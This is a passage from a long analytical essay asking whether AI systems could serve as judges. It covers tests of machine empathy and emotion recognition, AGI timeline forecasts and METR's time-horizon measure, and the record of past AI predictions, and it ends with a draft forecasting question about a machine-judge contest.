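High ratings show that a model can express compassion, but they are weaker evidence that it has understood anyone. "I understand how you feel" would fit almost any sad message, so a program could produce it without identifying what the message was about. Lv and colleagues found that models which relied on such formulas got lower ratings. Doubao's reply is better evidence of understanding because it depended on connecting the forgotten anniversary with the remembered birthday. Researchers could test this by changing the message so that the husband forgot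 the birthday too, and seeing whether the reply changes to fit. Passing many such tests would be good evidence of cognitive empathy, but the model's replies still couldn't establish whether it felt anything, because it learned to write them from people who did.

Supportive replies tend to take the side of the person who is upset. A judge, unlike a doctor or a friend, may have to comfort the tenant and then rule against her, and none of these studies tested that.

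### Faces and voices

Companies sell software that they say can read emotions from faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the science behind such claims. They asked how reliably a given emotion produces a given expression, whether the expression is specific to that emotion, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. They concluded that the links are far too weak to infer a feeling from a face alone. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they don't scowl, and people who are concentrating often do.

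The method for weighing evidence in the deposit dispute also applies to facial expressions. Suppose, with invented figures, that people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 15% of the time when they are not. A scowl then has a likelihood ratio of 2 as evidence of anger, lower than the ratio of 3 for the landlord's photograph as evidence of the stain. A better camera would detect scowls more accurately but would not change the scowl's ratio.

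Schlegel and colleagues describe automatic emotion recognition as about as accurate as human recognition. This is compatible with Barrett's review, because accuracy here means agreement with a label, which often records what an actor was trying to express or what observers thought they saw. A program can match such labels perfectly and still be wrong about what a person feels. The review gives equal reason to doubt human judges who believe they can see remorse in a defendant's face.

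Voices carry information too, but current models have trouble when a voice and its words disagree. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured this disagreement by placing both the words and the voice on three scales, each from −1 to 1. The scales are valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control). The mismatch is the distance between the two points:

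d = √((V₁ − V₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)² + (D₁ − D₂)²)

Suppose the tenant says "I'm fine, thank you" in a shaking voice. Her words might score 0.7, −0.3 and 0.3, and her voice −0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. The differences are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so d is about 1.56, which is large on scales of this length. If she had sounded as calm as her words, d would have been close to zero. (These scores are invented.)

Jing and Laban applied the measure to scripted emotional sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and online videos of people giving their opinions. The best result was 91%, for an OpenAI model on the scripted sentences, whose words made the emotion obvious. In all three collections, a greater mismatch made errors more likely when the models had access to the voice. It did not have this effect on simpler programs trained on the same measurements of the scripted sentences, and may even have helped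 them. The measurements evidently contained useful information that the language models seem to have combined badly.

Jing and Laban cite other research which found that audio models tend to follow the words and neglect the voice. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a voice and a face conflict, models tend to follow the voice, although it is not more reliable than the face. People also find such conflicts hard to judge. Mixed signals are common in court, where a witness may be trying to stay calm or an offender may have rehearsed his apology. For now, a court would do better to have a model work from what people say and do, and to ask them about their feelings, than to let it draw conclusions from a trembling voice.

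### Must a judge feel anything?

None of these tests can settle whether a judge needs feelings, because a person might score perfectly on all of them and still be indifferent to everyone in the courtroom. The best argument that indifference is a defect, which builds on Maroney's account of anger, is that emotions draw a judge's attention to what matters before she can say why. A judge who feels uneasy about evicting a family will read the file again, and may find a lawful exception or a wrong that no statute or checklist describes. Katz and Zamir's models had no such unease, and when told to follow the law they largely ignored injustice. In *Automating the science and art of judging*, Émile Chamberland (2024) argues more generally that people must describe a task formally before a machine can take it over, and that emotion tends to get lost in the description. Language models weaken this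 argument somewhat, because they learn from ordinary writing, which is full of emotion, and don't need a formal description of the task.

The best argument on the other side is that emotions are useful, but not because they are felt. Maroney herself describes anger as including judgments about a wrong, who is to blame and what should follow. A machine might make all three judgments without being angry. It could also look for hardship in every file, while a human judge's unease depends on who happens to arouse it. The judge noticed the tenant's fear because she cried. Another tenant in the same position might sit quietly because she is depressed, or because she grew up where people don't cry in front of officials, and a judge who relies on being moved may overlook her.

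The two sides disagree about whether a machine could notice a wrong that nobody had taught it to look for. Researchers could test this by comparing the machine with experienced judges on cases that contain an unfamiliar injustice. The tenant might still object that anyone with the power to make her homeless should be able to feel what that would be like, and such a test can't resolve that objection.

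## When do forecasters expect general AI, and do their dates cover law?

Forecasts of general AI predict what a system will be able to do, so they don't depend on whether a machine judge would feel anything. The typical dates in the main forecasts of 2026 still range from 2027 to 2050, because forecasters disagree about how fast research is moving and are predicting different achievements. Several of these achievements have little to do with hearing a case.

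### Definitions that include judges

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from April and May 2026, uses one of the strictest definitions of general AI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must do better than the 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Anyone must be able to buy it, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

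Judging is mainly non-physical work, so such a system would have to do most of it better than nine judges in ten. Because the system must meet this standard in every occupation, the forecast date is the date when it does so in the last one, and a machine judge could arrive years earlier. But under the 90% condition, if a judge's work consists of 20 tasks, the system could fail at two of them and still qualify, and those two could be questioning witnesses and passing sentence.

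The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the Institute's panel will agree that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

These years apply only if general AI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. On these figures, general AI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

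Surveys of AI researchers use an even broader definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, assuming that science continues undisrupted. They put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In a newer round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, it was earlier still, at 2042.

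"Every possible task" must include deciding a case. Yet the researchers surveyed in the 2024 paper did not expect a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. A judge's job is both a set of tasks and an occupation, so the survey gives two dates for law, almost 70 years apart. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, since a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job.

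### Definitions that test something else

On the forecasting website Metaculus, members of the public predict when two kinds of general AI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median answer of 3 September 2027 on 26 October 2026, from roughly 1,800 forecasters. The median for the "first general" system was 8 November 2030, from about 1,900. In July both medians had been much later, at August 2028 and October 2032. The median for the weakly general system has moved in both directions, as it had been October 2027 a year earlier.

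An early version of the criteria for the weaker system, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests:

- passing for human in a written conversation
- working out what pronouns refer to
- doing well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam
- exploring all 24 rooms of an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play

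The pronoun test requires some common sense. In "The landlady kept the tenant's deposit because she was greedy", "she" is the landlady, but if "greedy" is changed to "careless", "she" is probably the tenant. None of the tests is about law or emotion, although an examiner could raise either in the conversation. A system could pass all four tests without being able to say whether a stain is reasonable wear.

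The criteria for the "first general" system are harder. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them. The system must go undetected in a two-hour conversation, including images and sound, with people who are trying to expose it. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and average 90% on a large question set, with at least 75% in every subject.

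That question set includes law, but only as multiple choice. GPT-4.1 came close to 75% on the multiple-choice part of the Polish examination but failed the written judgment, so such a score is weak evidence that a system can judge. The long conversation might expose a system that misreads feelings, though nothing obliges the examiners to test for this. And the Ferrari could delay the date for a reason that doesn't matter to a court. The date also depends on who is forecasting, since the traders on Manifold expected 2036 under the same rules. (Their figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can push back.)

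The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI companies will reach particular stages of automation. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) defined an "Automated Coder" as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028.

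By November the group had moved to more ambitious milestones and earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Neither milestone involves law, but Lifland and colleagues also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which includes the work of judges, before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

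| Forecast | Date | What the system must do | Does that include judging a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes, except for up to a tenth of the tasks |
| *Thousands of AI Authors* | 2047 | Outperform people in every possible task | Yes |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | September 2027 | Conversation, pronouns, school mathematics, a video game | No |
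| Metaculus, "first general" | November 2030 | Longer conversation, exam questions, programming, a model car | Only multiple-choice questions on law |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Mid-2028 | Replace software engineers | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | Replace AI researchers | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automate all white-collar work | Yes |

The definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The forecasts by the Institute's experts and by Lifland and colleagues both cover law, but their dates are more than 20 years apart. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who chose to enter the project's forecasting exercise. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to enter such an exercise. The Institute also finished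 its survey in May, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's dates appeared.

### How METR measures progress

Much of the case for early dates rests on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

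METR's researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on a large collection of tasks. They then gave the same tasks to the models and found that a model's success depended strongly on how long people had needed. For each model, they fitted a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

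In January 2026 METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in their April update. By spring 2026 METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more.

The horizon would have to double about 3.3 times (log₂(160/16)) to grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work. That would take about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, 13 months if each takes four months, and 21 months if each takes 196 days. Counting from spring 2026, the horizon would reach 160 hours sometime between early 2027 and early 2028.

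METR published a newer version of the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Going from a week of work (40 hours) to a month (160 hours) takes two doublings, so at that rate models would reach a month of work in a little over seven months.

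The starting point for these calculations is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, describes an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the 3.3 doublings in the whole extrapolation from 16 hours to 160. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. For similar reasons, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The November version added longer tasks, which should help, but Kinniment and colleagues still say in their full title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

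Many forecasters also expect the doubling to slow. The Institute asked its panel when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings away, or less than six months at four months per doubling, so the experts' date is far too late unless the trend slows sharply.

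### Why a long horizon does not make a good judge

METR based its original measure mostly on software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often use the measure to argue that AI will soon replace knowledge workers in general. METR's own summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was more careful. It said that the connection with real-world impact was unclear, and that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

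The length of the deposit dispute is a poor guide to its difficulty. A judge might hear and decide it in an hour, so if software horizons carried over to law, a model with a 40-hour horizon should handle it easily. But the judge has to decide what counts as reasonable wear and whether to believe the tenant, and those questions are hard even in a short hearing.

Even for programming, nobody knows how long a horizon would correspond to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon would. Choosing a horizon that corresponds to a competent judge would be even harder.

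METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Scoring these arguments resembles deciding a hard case in law, because both require weighing arguments without a list of right answers.

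The likely reason is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when software can check success automatically, as it can in mathematics and programming. Software could also check whether a model counted the landlord's 30 days correctly. But developers need lawyers to grade a model's answer on whether four years of use should have left a carpet that grey, and lawyers disagree in hard cases.

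Courts also need far more than 50% success. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% but only about three hours at 80%. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, METR's formula gives a β of about 0.84 and would predict 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Few measurements support that end of the curve, so the figure only illustrates how quickly a horizon can shrink as the required reliability rises. A wrong finding about the carpet may also look the same as a right one, whereas a programmer can run a faulty program, see it fail and try again.

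Horizons on real work seem to be shorter even inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own researchers, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

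AI therefore has an even chance of success on these tasks at a length of no more than about four hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases his case for slower progress on this gap. He argues that tests with clear pass marks select for tidy tasks, while real work is messy, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the famous forecasts predicted. His evidence is good on how well AI performs now, but it supports slow progress less clearly, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

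### Will progress speed up or slow down?

The argument for very early dates is that AI now helps to improve AI. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic after spending 11 weeks inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. It found no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

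Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

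Others read the same evidence more cautiously. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine the strongest evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published report as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the company.

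The companies' forecasts are also early. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Both companies sell these systems and need investors to believe that the systems will keep improving, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while METR was working there. These commercial interests are a reason to discount the companies' forecasts, but they can't explain everything the companies publish. OpenAI released the figures that Naam uses to argue against the fast view, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development.

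Progress may slow because some recent growth may be impossible to repeat. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies began with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, also expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Even so, the post's median date for general AI is only three years away.

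The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, general AI will require a different design, and extending METR's curve can't predict when that will arrive. Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is general AI. His claim is only about that system, so someone could agree with him and still expect general AI in 2028.

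Lifland and colleagues expect an automated researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. For law, this is the weakest step in the argument for early dates. It might hold if better research finds ways to train judgment without an automatic check, or if skill in other fields carries over to law. But part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which decisions in hard cases are good, and a faster researcher wouldn't resolve that. It could also need time to observe real hearings and find out which witnesses had lied, which courts seldom learn. The early dates are therefore better evidence about programming and AI research than about judging.

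### A forecast about judges

Sourdin's forecast that a "Judge AI" was probable by 2028 is useful because it is about judging, and its date is earlier than Metaculus's for the "first general" system. But she didn't specify a test, so in 2028 lawyers could disagree about whether a program that decides small claims but has trouble with witnesses fulfills her forecast.

Volokh's blind contest, with safeguards against rewarding mere persuasiveness, would make a better forecasting question. Forecasters could give one date for a program passing it and another for passing a version in which competitors must also question live witnesses about events, where the organisers know what really happened. The first date would probably be much earlier, and the gap would indicate how much of a judge's work forecasters think a written test leaves out.

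## Why is the date so hard to forecast?

People have been forecasting machines with human abilities since computers were new, and some of their dates have already passed. The most famous forecasts gave dates that were far too early. Others were too cautious, or expected machines to take over jobs in an order that now looks wrong.

### Any work that a man can do

Sceptics often quote the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces the quotation to a 1960 essay, though writers often date it to 1965. The deadline was therefore 1980. No machine could understand a tenant's lease in 1980, and the systems of 2026 still can't do every kind of human work.

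Muehlhauser found two likely reasons for such optimism. Some early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that mastered it would show how to do everything else. Some also expected to learn fairly quickly how people think. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

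In context, though, Simon's sentence is less extreme than it sounds. He expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine checks deadlines a thousand times as fast as a judge but questions witnesses only slightly better. A court with few such machines would use them for deadlines and leave the witnesses to the judge. For this reason, Simon thought people would keep some face-to-face work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, argues that this part of the essay held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's predictions about AI research. Langlois expected people to specialise in judgment amid ambiguity and surprise, and machines in tasks with a clear structure, which is still a fair description of most courts. He also thought building narrow machines would continue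 to make economic sense, which fits less well now that companies sell general-purpose language models.

Some other early forecasts are less reliable evidence of what experts believed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which is better evidence. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years, which has been correct so far.

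Some forecasters changed their dates over time. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and by 1970 he guessed that an "ultraintelligent" machine would arrive in about 1994. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave no date. In 1961 he listed pattern recognition, judgment and insight among the things computers did badly. He suspected that these tasks needed a different kind of machine, in which no single component has an easily described job, as is largely true of today's neural networks.

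### Law firms in 2030

Lawyers have had their own alarming forecasts. Legal Futures' *Artificial intelligence will cause “structural collapse” of law firms by 2030* covers a 2014 report by the consultancy Jomati. Jomati's wording was milder than the headline. It wrote that the economic model of law firms was heading for a structural revolution or, "some might say", a collapse.

Large firms earn much of their money by charging clients for junior lawyers' hours. Jomati thought that software "bots" could be in general production by 2030 and that each would eventually do the work of a dozen juniors, so clients would refuse to pay for those hours. It expected the bots to be weak at decisions involving human factors, and it expected clients to value senior partners who could empathise with them. According to Law Times' *Associates threatened by artificial intelligence*, Jomati's founder, Tony Williams,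 acknowledged that earlier promises about robots had not come true.

This forecast still has more than three years to run, but so far Jomati has been roughly right about the technology and wrong about how quickly it would change the business. Language models already do some of the research and drafting that Jomati had in mind. Lawyers can use them for a monthly subscription, whereas Jomati expected a licence for one bot to cost about $500,000 initially. But large law firms have not collapsed, and they still employ junior lawyers, partly because someone has to check that the cases cited in a draft are real.

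### Judges before lawyers

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, tried to work out which jobs computers could take over most easily. Stanford Law School's *Will Tech Steal Judge Jobs?* (2015) gives their estimates for law: 3.5% for lawyers, 40.1% for judges, 40.9% for judges' clerks and 94.5% for paralegals. Lat found that judges ranked 271st and lawyers 115th on Frey and Osborne's list of 702 occupations, where a higher number means easier to automate.

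Frey and Osborne argued that computers could learn almost any task for which enough data existed. The exceptions were tasks that depend on skilled perception and handling of objects, on creativity or on social intelligence. They did not count subtle judgment as an exception, and thought algorithms might even have an advantage there because they lack some human biases. They cited a study in which experienced Israeli judges were more generous after a lunch break.

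The percentages look more precise than they are. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* explains that researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then produced estimates for the other occupations, and its estimates sometimes contradicted the original labels. For instance, the researchers had labelled judges' clerks as automatable, but the model's estimate was only 41%. The gap between judges and lawyers therefore depends heavily on how the model generalised from a small set of opinions.

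One outcome can't refute a 40% estimate, and Frey and Osborne asked what was technically possible, not what courts would accept. Still, their ranking of judges as easier to automate than lawyers looks doubtful in 2026. Lawyers routinely use AI for research and drafts, whereas the tests of fact-finding and discretion don't cover large parts of a judge's work. Frey and Osborne were partly right about bias. The sympathetic defendant who seems to have swayed federal judges had no effect on GPT-4o's rulings, but other models changed their rulings when researchers changed only the order of the parties.

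Axios' *Can judging be automated?* called the AI of 2018 "woefully unprepared" to judge. That was fair at the time but soon out of date for some written tasks. By 2025 GPT-5 could choose the legally correct state's law in every version of the accident case. The description may still be accurate for questioning witnesses, since hardly anyone has tested AI on that.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that a mechanical judge would be extremely conservative and would consider only the text of the law. Katz and Zamir's experiments largely support this view. He also said that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court decisions that denied citizenship to Black Americans and upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, without realising decades later that it had been wrong. A current model can explain what was wrong with both decisions because its training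 text includes decades of criticism. Nobody knows whether a model trained only on texts from before 1857 would have objected to *Dred Scott*.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away against a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the middle of any range, and if a forecaster gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year.

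Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that predicting a date about 20 years away makes a forecaster's work seem important without risking embarrassment during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

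Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions became well known, but it came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong recounted with proper groups. This time 54% of the predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead.

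The groups do differ, though that doesn't show which is more accurate. Some clustering remains, but Muehlhauser gives a reason not to read much into it. About 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The pattern may reflect those circles more than forecasting in general. Even so, two recent surveys fit it. AI researchers chose 2047 in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts chose 2050 in 2026, both 24 years ahead. But Metaculus and the AI Futures Project now give much nearer dates.

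Grace's correction does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such forecasts are likely to be poor. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but people who forecast general AI have never seen it arrive.

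Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes only effort and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. Companies can predict fairly well when they will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century. METR's rising time horizons are useful for forecasting if only grind remains. They can't be used to predict when a machine judge will be built if building one requires a new way to train judgment where there is no answer key, because nobody knows how long it will take to find one.

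### Every task or every occupation

The wording of a question can shift the answer by decades, and this seems to have happened with the two dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 researchers the same question about every *occupation*. The answers were also far apart in the two earlier surveys.

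| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives the date as 122 years away.)

AI Impacts does not know what caused the gap but suggests several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines, although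 they were told to consider only what was feasible.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of succeeding, and others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 or 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording produces better forecasts, so its headline date of 2047 gives them equal weight.

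The wording causes a particular problem for judging. Respondents were told in both definitions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as "being accepted as a jury member". This sensibly separates ability from public acceptance, but respondents had to decide for themselves what it excluded. They may have disagreed, for example, about whether making a tenant feel heard was an ordinary task or something only a human could do. The survey doesn't show how many thought about courts at all.

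The AI researchers surveyed most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated. Legal jobs were not in the top five categories. Programming has since become one of the things language models do best, so even experts may misjudge where their own field falls in the order of automation.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have often underestimated recent AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. Based on recent results, it concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. The forecasters disagreed, though, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. An earlier study by the Institute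 found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects and comprehension of long texts.

Forecasters have also had successes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on a test of AI research tasks and a test of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others, of computer use and software repair. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the forecasters' comments, Epoch AI suspects that some of them ignored the existing trend and simply expected the test to be hard. All these forecasts covered a short period and concerned exact scores, conditions close to those in which Armstrong and Sotala would expect people to forecast well.

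Some scores rise too suddenly for past results to be much help. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone who took the first score to mean that the ability was many years away would have been wrong. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used features designed by OpenAI. A forecast of "the best score" would have needed to specify the software, which changed the result by 37 points.

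### Why judging may not follow

All these tests have an answer key, which makes it easier to train models for them. A judge's decision about a carpet has no answer key, and later events seldom show whether it was right. Few people appeal over a deposit, and an appeal court would mostly check whether the judge applied the law correctly. An appeal might take months and still not establish whether the stain was there when the tenant left. A developer training a model on such decisions would learn slowly, and partly from mistakes that nobody had corrected.

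Disagreement among experts also limits what a score can measure. Suppose lawyers split 75% to 25% on each of a hundred hard cases. A system that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen lawyer 75% of the time, and no system can do better. Two randomly chosen lawyers agree with each other 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Only 12.5 points separate an ordinary lawyer from the highest possible score, so a jump as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3 could not happen above the ordinary lawyer's level. Gaining all 12.5 points would show only that a system can identify the majority view, which may be wrong.

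Models may still improve quickly at judging. Skills they learn on scored tasks may carry over, and the leading models on *JusticeAxis* already came closest to the lawyers' sound judgment in most cases. This improvement might go unnoticed, because no regular test covers live witnesses, disputed facts and legal reasons together. Forecasters would need such a test to measure how far systems have come and to check their own forecasts.

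### A question that someone could settle

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2023 that human judges "will be around for a while", as Lat reports. He is probably right, but his prediction has no date or test, so nobody could show that it was wrong. A useful question about machine judges would specify the cases, the applicable law, the form of the evidence, the human competitors, the markers and the help the machine may have. The following draft does this for a version of Volokh's blind contest with live witnesses.

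In what year, if any before 2051, will an AI system first pass this test?

1. An independent body holds a contest every two years. It stages 200 new disputes between landlords and tenants under the law of England and Wales, each worth less than £10,000. Volunteers act out the events beforehand, so the organisers know what happened.
2. The developers choose one version of the system in advance and finish training it before the organisers write the disputes. It may search legal sources, but no person may help it during the contest, and it may cost no more per case than a human judge.
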